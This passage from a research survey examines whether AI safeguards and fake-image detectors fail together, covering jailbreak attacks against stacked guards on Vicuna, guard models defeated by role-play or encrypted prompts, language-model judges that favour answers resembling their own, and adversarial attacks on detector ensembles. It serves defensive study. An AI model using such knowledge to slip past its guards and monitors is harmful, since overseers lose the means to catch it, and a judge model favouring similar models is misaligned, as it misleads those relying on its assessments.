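They then measured three quantities that people often confuse. One is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker can word them differently for each. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the failure correlation r was between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like a strong shared weakness.

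However, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, as a control, and compared which requests succeeded each time. The results correlated at 0.62 on average, even without safeguards that could share a weakness. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, and the control's own three correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards therefore clearly failed together more than two runs of the same attack without a safeguard.

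This result is less informative than it sounds, because most of the safeguards hardly worked. Five of them let through about as many attacks as no safeguard. Comparing two of those is almost the same as comparing two runs on the unprotected model, so one would expect a correlation near 0.62.

The guard model worked, and its failures correlated only weakly with those of the other safeguards (r = 0.01 to 0.11). These low values do not show that it failed on different requests. Nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past the likelihood filter, yet their r was only 0.11, because r cannot exceed about 0.11 when one safeguard misses 3% of requests and the other misses 72%.

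The second quantity is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the joint-failure formula describes. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from all the attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 with each other and with the unprotected model, but only because neither blocked any prompts. The guard model blocked 786. A high correlation can thus mean that two safeguards are inactive, which researchers can discover only by testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

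The third quantity is the share of attacks that get past the whole stack when the attacker targets all the safeguards together. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting the requests that succeeded against all six when each was attacked separately. They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards.

Random variation in the attack could explain much of this gap. Two runs with no safeguard each succeeded on about 74% of requests and correlated at 0.62, so both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. The prediction method would therefore predict that a stack of two useless safeguards stops an extra 7% of attacks. The gap was similar, at 7 to 9 percentage points, in the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as stacks.

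The evidence that safeguards interact is better on harmless prompts, where the attack plays no part. Of 100 harmless prompts, the model refused 60 with at least one safeguard used on its own, so the full stack should refuse 60% if the safeguards did not interact. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had answered under every individual safeguard. On a larger set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

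The results also depend on the attack. A second kind of attack, which made far fewer attempts, got 19% of requests past the guard model, compared with 3% for the first. Again, no pair of safeguards was clearly above its own control.

### Why the backbone question remains open

The safeguards in this experiment all protected the same model, Vicuna, but did not share a pretraining source. Vicuna produced every answer, and several safeguards also used its features or word probabilities. Only the guard model was a separately pretrained classifier. Because the experiment included just one guard model, it could not compare two guards that share a backbone with two that have different backbones.

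The two probes most resemble the detectors in earlier sections because both are linear heads on the same frozen network. Their correlation, 0.646, was the highest of any pair. But neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the main attack had adapted to it, so the correlation mostly reflects which requests Vicuna would answer without the probes.

Much of the correlation arose because some requests got harmful answers more easily than others, whatever the safeguard. After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that gave each request its own difficulty, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software.

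However, this measure of difficulty also includes Vicuna's own weaknesses. A request may succeed easily because it would fool any model or because Vicuna handles it badly. Allowing for difficulty therefore removes part of any effect of sharing Vicuna as the protected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that testing the shared model's influence would require changing that model while keeping the safeguards the same.

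They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more firmly, but attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time. The control's three values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide for a useful comparison. Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation on this model, so the 71% figure does not hold for every model.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards for AI agents' actions. Language-model judges missed the same cases far more often than they would if their errors were independent, while the errors of a rule-based filter and a judge were close to independent.

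### Errors across model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether related models share errors, using general-purpose language models. It compares answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

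After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company showed only modestly more of this agreement, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard. On the smaller one, accuracy mattered more than the company. Two models each one standard deviation above the average accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

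One pair in the data resembles two detectors on the same backbone. Llama 3.2 90B Vision is based on a text-only Llama model, and when it and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A buyer who chooses models from two vendors may therefore get less variety than expected.

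These percentages do not translate directly into failure correlations for detectors. A detector has only two possible outputs, so two detectors that are both wrong about an input always give the same wrong answer. The useful figure for detectors is how often both are wrong about the same input.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is easier to apply to detectors. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

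κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely. For two detectors that give yes-or-no verdicts and have the same error rate, κ equals the correlation between their errors.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. If detectors follow the same pattern, replacing one leading model with another may add less variety as models improve.

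Goel and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges of other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct against 41%). A guard model might similarly overlook harmful answers from a related language model, but these judges assessed correctness, not harm.

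Two further studies directly measured the correlation between judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. The last two columns of the table apply the studies' average correlations to a hypothetical pair of detectors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs.

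| Study | r within a family | r across families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Independent detectors would both miss the same 1%. In this example, choosing a different model family removes only a minority of the excess above that rate. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger difference in *SynthAVE* may partly reflect its use of several prompts, since two prompts for the same model should produce especially similar errors.

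Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation, measuring difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed in their answers to each question. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty explained far less here than in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, but they measured difficulty on the protected model itself, and questions that divide people are not necessarily hard for language models.

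None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared backbone. Models from the same company may have been pretrained separately, and models from different companies may have learned from much the same text.

### Comparisons of guard models

Published comparisons of guard models rarely report which models miss the same prompts. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), proposes an evaluation framework that covers how many attacks a safeguard stops, how much computing it needs and how many harmless prompts it blocks, but not whether different safeguards miss the same attacks.

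In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, and 291 of the prompts defeated at least seven models. If the models had failed independently, at the rates Young reports for harmful and harmless prompts, only about 140 prompts would have defeated that many. Most of the 291 asked the model to play a role or presented the request as research. The guards clearly shared failures, but the count doesn't show whether guards with the same base model shared more of them.

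Young tested two guards that different companies built on the same Llama 3.1 model, Llama Guard 3 8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. Llama Guard correctly flagged 21.8% of the harmful prompts and Nemotron 44.8%, so further training had made them behave quite differently. From these scores alone, both could have missed the same prompts in anywhere from 33% to 55% of harmful cases, compared with 43% if their errors were independent. Young's prompt-by-prompt results could show the actual overlap for this pair, but the paper doesn't break down shared errors by base model.

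A guard's base model does not always determine how it fails. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models on long inputs and sorted them into five groups by how they failed. Three guards built on Qwen models fell into three different groups: YuFeng-XGuard often missed harmful text in the middle of a long input, Qwen3Guard-Stream became unreliable to different degrees on prompts and answers, and PolyGuard remained robust. WildGuard and ShieldGemma, built on Mistral and Gemma, both collapsed on long inputs. The groups describe general types of failure, so two guards in the same group might still miss different prompts.

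Young found another failure shared by guards built on different base models. The Nemotron guard answered harmful requests instead of classifying them in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Young suspects that both reverted to their earlier training as general assistants. If so, the failure would depend more on the type of pretrained model than on which one was used.

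Some inputs also make almost every guard less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that encrypted instructions reduced performance more than any other disguise they tested, even among the strongest guards. On the protected model's final answers, F1 fell to 35.2% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 29.9% for PolyGuard-8B. Both are built on Qwen, but guards built on other models were also affected, so replacing Qwen would probably not solve the problem.

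The guards differ more under other attacks. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test collection unrelated to the PolyGuard model, applied attacks to harmful examples that five guards had all flagged correctly. On average, 19.8% of the attacked examples got past WildGuard, compared with more than 60% for Aegis and more than 90% for Granite Guardian 5B. The guards differed in training as well as in base model, so WildGuard's advantage may not come from Mistral, its base model.

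### Detectors of AI-written text

Many detectors of AI-written text are fine-tuned versions of the public models RoBERTa or DeBERTa. Research on these detectors has mostly compared their accuracy under different conditions rather than examined the errors they share.

Dugan and colleagues (2024), whose text benchmark is also called RAID, found that different attacks worked against different detectors. They concluded that an attacker who knows neither the type of detector nor its training data would have difficulty fooling it. Training data had a large effect on accuracy. A RoBERTa detector trained on text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was more than 95% accurate on GPT-2 text in five subject areas, but rarely exceeded 60% on text from other generators. A detector with another backbone could have the same gap if trained on the same data.

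Detectors can also share a weakness in the step before the backbone. A text detector first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, or inserting invisible characters, can disrupt this step while leaving the text readable. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that restores the ordinary characters before the text is split. The defence raised the detection rate for these two attacks from 11% and 1% to 97%. It also helped a detector with a different design against both attacks, which suggests that the weakness did not depend on DeBERTa.

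The same study shows that two detectors with the same backbone can differ in their vulnerability to attacks because of their training data. Mady and colleagues fine-tuned one DeBERTa detector on a collection that included attacked texts, and another on a version of that collection with the ordinary characters restored. They tested both without the defence, at false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. At the 1% rate, attacks reduced the detection rate by 3.4 percentage points for the detector trained on the original collection and by 15.8 points for the other.

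No controlled study appears to have tested whether guard models, or detectors of AI-written text, share more failures when they share a backbone. Choi and colleagues came close when they rebuilt their guard on WildGuard's base model, but they compared overall scores, not which inputs both guards missed. The RoBERTa experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* measured shared failures, with mixed results, but across different tasks and without an attacker.

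## Whether combining different backbones helps

If a detector built on CLIP and one built on DINO miss different images, running both allows each to catch images the other misses. Builders claim that such combinations are more accurate on images that are degraded or come from unfamiliar generators, and that they resist an attacker who targets all the detectors at once. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, because such an attacker searches for changes that fool every detector.

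### Accuracy on degraded images

INTSIG entered both NTIRE contests with detectors that add a MetaCLIP 2 model to several DINOv3 models. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HEDGE*, describe the entry for AI-generated images. It combines three DINOv3 models from successive stages of training, a fourth that receives images at a higher resolution, and one MetaCLIP 2 model. The team measured the AUROC of several combinations on 1,250 clean and 1,250 distorted images:

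| Members | Clean images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Three DINOv3 models | 0.9880 | 0.8995 |
| The three and the higher-resolution DINOv3 | 0.9894 | 0.9041 |
| The three and MetaCLIP 2 | 0.9895 | 0.9055 |
| All five | 0.9898 | 0.9087 |

Adding MetaCLIP 2, a new backbone, to the first three models raised the AUROC on distorted images by 0.0060. Adding another DINOv3 model at a higher resolution raised it by 0.0046. The difference of 0.0014 could be due to chance. If half the images are real, an AUROC near 0.9 measured on 1,250 images has a standard error of about 0.009, although some of this error cancels out when two combinations are tested on the same images.

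The MetaCLIP 2 model also differs from the higher-resolution DINOv3 model in its training objective, its resolution and how much of the backbone the team fine-tuned. Wu and colleagues do not report its score alone, but it still added 0.0046 when the higher-resolution model was already present, so the two do not simply duplicate each other.

*LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's deepfake entry, which placed second. Three of its five members score the whole image. Two of these use the same DINOv3 Huge model at different resolutions, and the third uses MetaCLIP 2. The other two members are DINOv3 Large models that score small patches and average the scores of the most suspicious tenth.

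| Members | Best single member | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Huge at two resolutions, MetaCLIP 2 | 0.8684 | 0.8812 | 0.0128 |
| Two DINOv3 Large models | 0.8487 | 0.8612 | 0.0125 |
| All five | 0.8684 | 0.8901 | 0.0217 |

Combining the two DINOv3 Large models gave as large a gain as combining the group with two backbones. The paper has no test that leaves out only MetaCLIP 2, so that model's contribution to the final score is unknown. MetaCLIP 2 was trained on about 150,000 images, compared with about 21,000 for each of the others, so any benefit from including it may come partly from the extra data.

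A detector can score well without combining backbones. Hopf and colleagues report that the contest's winner, ShallowReal, used a single DINOv3 Large model and reached an AUROC of 0.9168 on the private test, compared with 0.8824 for LOGER.

Both INTSIG papers attribute their gains to less correlated errors between different backbones, but neither reports a failure correlation. Their remaining errors suggest why the gains are small. LOGER typically fails on images with heavy noise, severe blur or near-darkness, which may leave little evidence for any backbone to find. HEDGE had its lowest accuracy, 82.1%, on a collection with many partially edited images. B-Free, a detector whose training data included such edits, reached 87.1%. HEDGE probably lacked the relevant training data, which a second backbone does not supply.

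### Turning several scores into one verdict

The benefit of a second detector also depends on the rule that combines the two. Suppose the two detectors from the earlier example, which each miss 10% of fakes, also falsely flag 5% of real images. The system can flag an image when either detector does, or only when both do. If the errors are independent, the first rule misses 1% of fakes and falsely flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of real images. The second misses 19% and falsely flags 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The table adds the case in which both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.6:

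| Rule | Misses, r = 0 | False flags, r = 0 | Misses, r = 0.6 | False flags, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Flag if either fires | 1% | 9.75% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Flag only if both fire | 19% | 0.25% | 13.6% | 3.1% |

On a platform that receives a million images, 10,000 of them fake, one detector would miss 1,000 fakes and falsely flag 49,500 real images. If two such detectors made independent errors, flagging an image when either one flags it would miss only 100 fakes but falsely flag 96,525 real images. Flagging an image only when both do would miss 1,900 fakes and falsely flag 2,475 real images.

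The drop in misses from 10% to 1% therefore comes with more false flags. To keep false flags at 5% under the "either" rule, a builder has to make each detector stricter, so that it falsely flags only about 2.5% of real images. Each detector then misses more than 10% of fakes, and the pair misses more than 1%.

To pass off a fake, an attacker must fool both detectors under the "either" rule but only the weaker one under the "both" rule. Schneier worried that an attacker facing two varieties of software would likewise need to defeat only the weaker one. To discredit a genuine photograph, the attacker needs a false alarm from only one detector under the "either" rule but from both under the "both" rule.

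Many mixtures instead average their members' scores, often before the sigmoid, where scores are unbounded. Suppose one detector gives a fake a score of +3 (0.95 after the sigmoid), and an attacker has pushed the other detector's score down to −9. The average is −3 (0.05 after the sigmoid), so the fake passes even though one detector confidently flagged it.

Adding more members does not necessarily prevent this. In the next example, four of five detectors give a fake a score of +2 and the attacker has pushed the fifth to −10:

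| Rule | Combined result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the sigmoid | −0.4, or 0.40 after the sigmoid | Real |
| Average after the sigmoid | 0.70 | Fake |
| Majority vote | Four of five say "fake" | Fake |

LOGER averages its members' outputs before the sigmoid, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage, "allowing a confident minority opinion to influence the final decision". This rule had the highest AUROC on the contest's images, at 0.8901, compared with 0.8887 for averaging after the sigmoid and 0.8812 for majority voting. But for a system that expects attacks, the gain of 0.0014 over averaging after the sigmoid does not justify the risk that the confident minority is the one member an attacker has fooled.

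HEDGE's safeguard against outliers covers only one of its five members, the higher-resolution DINOv3 model, which the system ignores if it disagrees with at least three of the other four. The safeguard covers that model because it was the only one that often disagreed alone on the training images. MetaCLIP 2 has a 30% weight and no such check, so if an attacker fooled it badly, its score would stay in the average. A safeguard based on ordinary errors may not work against errors that an attacker causes.

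### Attacks on combined defences

Researchers have tried for almost a decade to build strong defences by combining weak ones. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew every component. The attacker succeeded on every image against two of the combinations and also defeated the third.

The third combination is the closest to a mixture of detectors. An image classifier was combined with three published detectors of adversarial examples, and an alarm was raised if any of them fired. The changes needed to fool the classifier had an average length of 0.11 without the detectors and 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%, and were still imperceptible. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

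The other two combinations had members designed to complement each other. One compared a classifier's answers on an image with its answers on simplified copies, which had either fewer colours or smoothed pixels. On handwritten digits, evading the whole combination took a change 23% larger than evading the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it took a smaller change, 0.60 against 0.95. The other combination used many classifiers, each specialised in certain classes, and evading it took a change 81% larger than evading a single classifier.

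Geometry helps explain why fooling several detectors is only a little harder than fooling one. Suppose n detectors are equally sensitive to small changes and their gradients are at right angles, so that an attack on one does not affect the others. If an attacker divides a change of fixed length equally among them, each detector's score moves 1/√n as far as it would if the whole change were aimed at that detector. Fooling all of them therefore takes a change about √n times as long, which is 1.41 times for two detectors, 1.73 for three and 2 for four.

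An attack with the usual budget of 8/255 on two unrelated backbones would therefore be roughly as strong against each as a 5.7/255 attack on that backbone alone. Combining backbones this way helps much only if the detectors can withstand 5.7/255. The attacker loses even less strength when the gradients are partly aligned. Gradients that pointed in opposite directions would make the attack harder, but training detectors to recognise the same fakes is unlikely to produce them.

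### Members trained to differ

The next generation of defences tried to create such differences during training. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, describe four of them, all designed for ordinary image classifiers:

- ADP (2019) trains the members to disagree about the wrong answers, so that an attacker has trouble steering them all to the same mistake.
- GAL penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions.
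- DVERGE (2020) trains each member on adversarial examples made from another.
- TRS (2021) penalises similar gradients, as GAL does, and also sharp curves in the loss.

ADP's idea has nothing to work on in a detector of fakes, because there is only one wrong answer. The other three could apply.

TRS follows from bounds that relate transfer to two quantities, the alignment of the gradients and the smoothness of the loss. A standard inequality shows why alignment alone is not enough. Let L be the loss of the second model, g its gradient at the image x, and β a limit on how quickly that gradient can change. For an altered image x + d,

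L(x + d) ≤ L(x) + g · d + (β/2) ‖d‖²

Demontis and colleagues use the middle term in their approximation. If the attacker follows the first model's gradient and the two gradients are at right angles, this term is zero, but the last term may still be large. Suppose the second model's gradient has length 10 and the change has length 0.5. A direct attack on that model would raise its loss by about 5. An attack made on the first model has no first-order effect on the second model's loss, but the last term could raise it by as much as 5 if β = 40, and by only 0.5 if β = 4. Smoothness thus ensures that gradients at right angles at the original image still limit the attack's effect at the altered one.

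*DVERGE* (2020) compared its method with two of the others on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles with five members when the attacker knows all of them. A budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255:

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.2% | 11.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 32.2% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% |

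Even in these tests, none of the ensembles withstood an attack near the usual budget. The paper also points out that ADP, with eight members and a budget of 0.02, had 4.9% accuracy when the attacker knew the whole system (white-box) but only 0.4% when the attacker worked from surrogates. Knowing more should never make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack probably missed adversarial changes that existed.

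ADP's developers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Other researchers re-tested it and cut that accuracy to 0% by running the standard attack for longer, repeating it and adding a different kind of attack.

Yu and colleagues then identified two reasons why standard attacks make such ensembles look more robust than they are. Averaging scores after converting them to probabilities can flatten the gradient that an attack follows. Members trained to have different gradients can also cancel each other out, so the combined gradient gives the attack little useful direction. Their attack weights each member by how easy it is to fool. It reduced most of the ensembles to 0% accuracy or close to it on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.02. An ensemble that averaged raw scores could fail even when most members still gave the right answer, as in the example with five detectors.

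*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined groups of three networks trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS, three methods for making the members differ. Attacks on one member often failed on the others, but no member was robust to an attack aimed at it. Training members to differ therefore offers some protection from an attacker who has a surrogate for only one of them, but each member remains weak against an attacker who can target all of them at once.

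A better combining rule may not solve the problem. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence gave one network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. It adjusted the scores and used the third-highest for each class instead of the average, so that one extreme prediction could not dominate. A standard attack with a budget of 8/255 left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

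Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced that rule with a plain average, attacked the simpler version, and then tested the altered images on the original defense. With this and some other known improvements to the attack, they cut accuracy to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The rule had made the weakness harder for the attack to find but had not removed it.

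An early version of the re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. A developer of the defence discovered it, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

### Detectors that each see different frequencies

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, took a more direct approach to detecting diffusion-generated images. Any image can be written as a sum of patterns, from broad gradations to fine detail, each with its own frequency. Image generators leave traces across a wide range of these frequencies, and Hooda and colleagues found that a detector can work well with as little as 6% of them. They divided the frequencies among four ResNet-50 networks, with no overlap, and trained each network on adversarial examples.

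If a change to any one frequency affects only one detector, the detectors' gradients are orthogonal by design. Combining CLIP with DINO does not guarantee this, because both backbones process the whole image.

Hooda and colleagues compared D4 with three ensembles of different network designs. In each of six attacks, the attacker could submit up to 50,000 versions of an image and see the verdicts, which they estimate would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial service. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over the six attacks, each on 100 images:

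| Detector | Members | Average precision without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet | EfficientNet, Xception, ResNet-50 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| ARDD | VGG16, Inception, Xception | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| ARDD, trained on adversarial examples | VGG19, vision transformer, Wide ResNet | 100% | 18% to 97% |
| One network with all frequencies, trained on adversarial examples | ResNet-50 | 98% | 6% to 93% |
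| D4 | Four ResNet-50s with separate frequencies | 93% | 0% to 28% |

The ensembles in the first three rows are the most relevant to mixed backbones. Their developers expected different designs to learn different features, but at least one attack defeated each ensemble almost every time. D4 used four networks of the same design and did far better, so the input each network receives may matter more than its design. However, D4's protection lowered average precision from 98% to 93%.

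Their theory explains the benefit in terms of how many separate directions of change would fool the system. For n similar detectors with separate frequencies, under the "either" rule and a limit on the total length of the change, the number of such directions is about

k ≈ ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

Here ε is the attacker's budget, ‖g‖ is the length of one detector's gradient, and γ is the rise in loss needed to change its verdict. If ε‖g‖ is 20 times γ, about 400 directions work against one detector and about 100 work against four detectors together. An attacker searching by trial and error therefore has fewer directions to find, but one who can calculate the gradients needs only one of the 100.

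An attacker who holds copies of all four D4 members matters most when backbones are public. Hooda and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work, so D4's results against repeated queries do not show that it would withstand this attacker.

They also combined D4 with an older detector trained on ProGAN, flagging an image as fake if either detector did. Attacks on GAN images succeeded every time against the older detector, 11% to 28% of the time against D4, and 54% to 67% against the pair. The pair probably did worse than D4, even though a fake had to get past both detectors, because D4 missed many GAN images before any attack. The pair caught more of these, but only through the older detector, which the attack could always fool. Adding a second detector can therefore catch more fakes without making those extra detections robust to attack.

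### CLIP and DINO under a joint attack

The INTSIG papers do not show whether a mixture of today's backbones would resist adversarial attacks better, because their robustness tests include compression, resizing and blur but no adversarial examples. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised single images against seven varied detectors at once, so a joint attack is feasible.

Musso and colleagues' results for single backbones give a rough idea of what to expect. Their white-box attack fooled the CLIP detector on every image it had classified correctly and the DINOv2 detector on 62%. If a system used both detectors and flagged an image when either fired, the same kind of attack could get at most about 62% of the fakes past it, because each fake would still have to fool DINOv2. A DINOv2 detector alone offers that much protection. Adding CLIP helps further only by making the attack use part of its budget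 to fool CLIP too.

If both detectors had to flag an image, the attacker could ignore DINOv2 and fool only CLIP, so the pair would be much weaker than DINOv2 by itself. Averaging the scores falls somewhere between the two rules, depending on how far the attacker can push CLIP's score. Adding a fragile backbone to a sturdier one can make the system more accurate on ordinary images but easier to attack.

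The mixture has a clearer advantage against an attacker who prepares for only one of its backbones. Images that Musso and colleagues altered using CLIP fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time, so the "either" rule would catch most of them. This protection ends if the attacker guesses the second backbone.

Some detectors that combine two backbones also depend on one more than the other. HCMUS-Aqua, which placed fourth in the NTIRE deepfake contest, combined DINOv2 and CLIP. Hopf and colleagues describe a system with three parts, two that use DINOv2 alone and a third that joins DINOv2's features to CLIP's. An attack that shifts DINOv2's features would therefore affect all three parts, while one that shifts CLIP's would affect only the third, which has 40% of the weight.

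HCMUS-Aqua rounds each part's probability to the nearest tenth before averaging, which limits how far one part can pull the result. Rounding also removes the gradient that standard attacks follow, so they might fail for the same reason they first failed on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A fair test would attack a version without the rounding and then submit the altered images to the real system.

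To isolate the value of a second backbone, such a test would also need to compare a mixed pair of detectors with pairs that share a backbone. The three pairs could be two CLIP detectors, two DINO detectors, and one of each, all trained on the same images. They would use the same combining rule and have the same false-positive rate, and the attacker would know both detectors in each pair. If the mixed pair withstood larger attack budgets than both of the others, the gain would be due to the different backbones.

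## Making a shared backbone harder to attack

Instead of running several backbones side by side, which leaves each as weak as before, a developer can strengthen the shared backbone so that every detector built on it benefits. Bommasani and colleagues had this in mind when they called a foundation model a possible security "choke point". The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples against the model during training and teaches it to classify them correctly.

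### Which part to train

A builder with a frozen backbone can apply adversarial training to the head alone, but a head can only reweight the features it receives. In the earlier example with two features, the head (−1, 3) ignored a shift of (−3, −1), and adversarial training might find such a head. A shift of (−3, −2) would still lower its score from 2 to −1, and the detector would classify the fake as real. CLIP outputs 768 features, which gives an attacker many shifts to try. A better head also protects only one detector.

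Training the whole detector also changes the backbone, but it can fail completely. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of adversarial training on detectors of AI-generated images. Accuracy stayed around 50%, the level of guessing, on both altered and unaltered images. The same training did not collapse on the task of telling dogs from cats.

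To explain this, they split the information that an attacked image's features carry about its label Y into two parts:

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

Z is the features of the original image, ΔZ is the shift that the attack causes in them, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the fake-image detector they tracked, the first term stayed near zero throughout training, so the network never learned to recognise even unaltered fakes. One plausible reason is that the traces of a good fake are about as faint as the changes that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. Adversarial training does not always cause this collapse. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hooda and colleagues compared with D4 had an average precision of 98%.

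A developer can also harden the backbone before anyone builds a detector on it. The training needs no fakes, and one round can serve many detectors.

### Robust versions of CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compare two ways of hardening CLIP's image encoder. The older one, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the names of their classes, which can distort its features for anything outside those classes. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. For each image x, it looks for the altered version z whose features are furthest from those that the original CLIP gives x:

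L(x) = max ‖F′(z) − F(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

F is the original CLIP and F′ is the new version. Training adjusts F′ to make L(x) small.

A small L(x) protects linear heads for any task. If a head with weights w uses the new backbone, its score for an altered image differs from the old detector's score for the original image by at most ‖w‖√L(x), as long as the change to the image stays within ε. With ‖w‖ = 2 and L(x) = 0.25, the scores differ by at most 1. A fake that scored 2 would score at least 1 after the attack, and the detector would still flag it.

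FARE also keeps the features of unaltered images close to the old ones, so a head trained on ordinary CLIP may work on the new version without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues made this swap in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them. The hardening took about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP.

They also tested each version on 13 image collections, by comparing an image's features with those of each class name. The table gives average accuracy under white-box attacks, with the budget used in hardening after each name:

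| Version of CLIP | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Hardening gave CLIP, which had no resistance to attack, some resistance, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 19 percentage points. Under an attack with half the usual budget of 8/255, every version still classified at most a third of the images correctly. FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes almost entirely from a two-class dataset of tissue images. FARE scored 50% on that dataset with or without an attack, the same score a model would get by giving every image the same answer.

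The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also varied between datasets. With FARE at 2/255, accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, while accuracy on some collections of everyday objects hardly changed. The average loss is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy a detector of fakes would lose.

Hardening CLIP worked far better against attackers who used the original CLIP than against those who used the hardened version. With the original CLIP, LLaVA's captions scored 115.5 on unaltered photographs and 25.5 on photographs altered using OpenFlamingo, which shares the backbone. With CLIP hardened by FARE at 2/255, LLaVA's captions for the same altered photographs scored 115.9, so the attack no longer worked. When the attacker used the hardened LLaVA, the score fell to 31.0. Robust versions of CLIP are public, so attackers can download them too.

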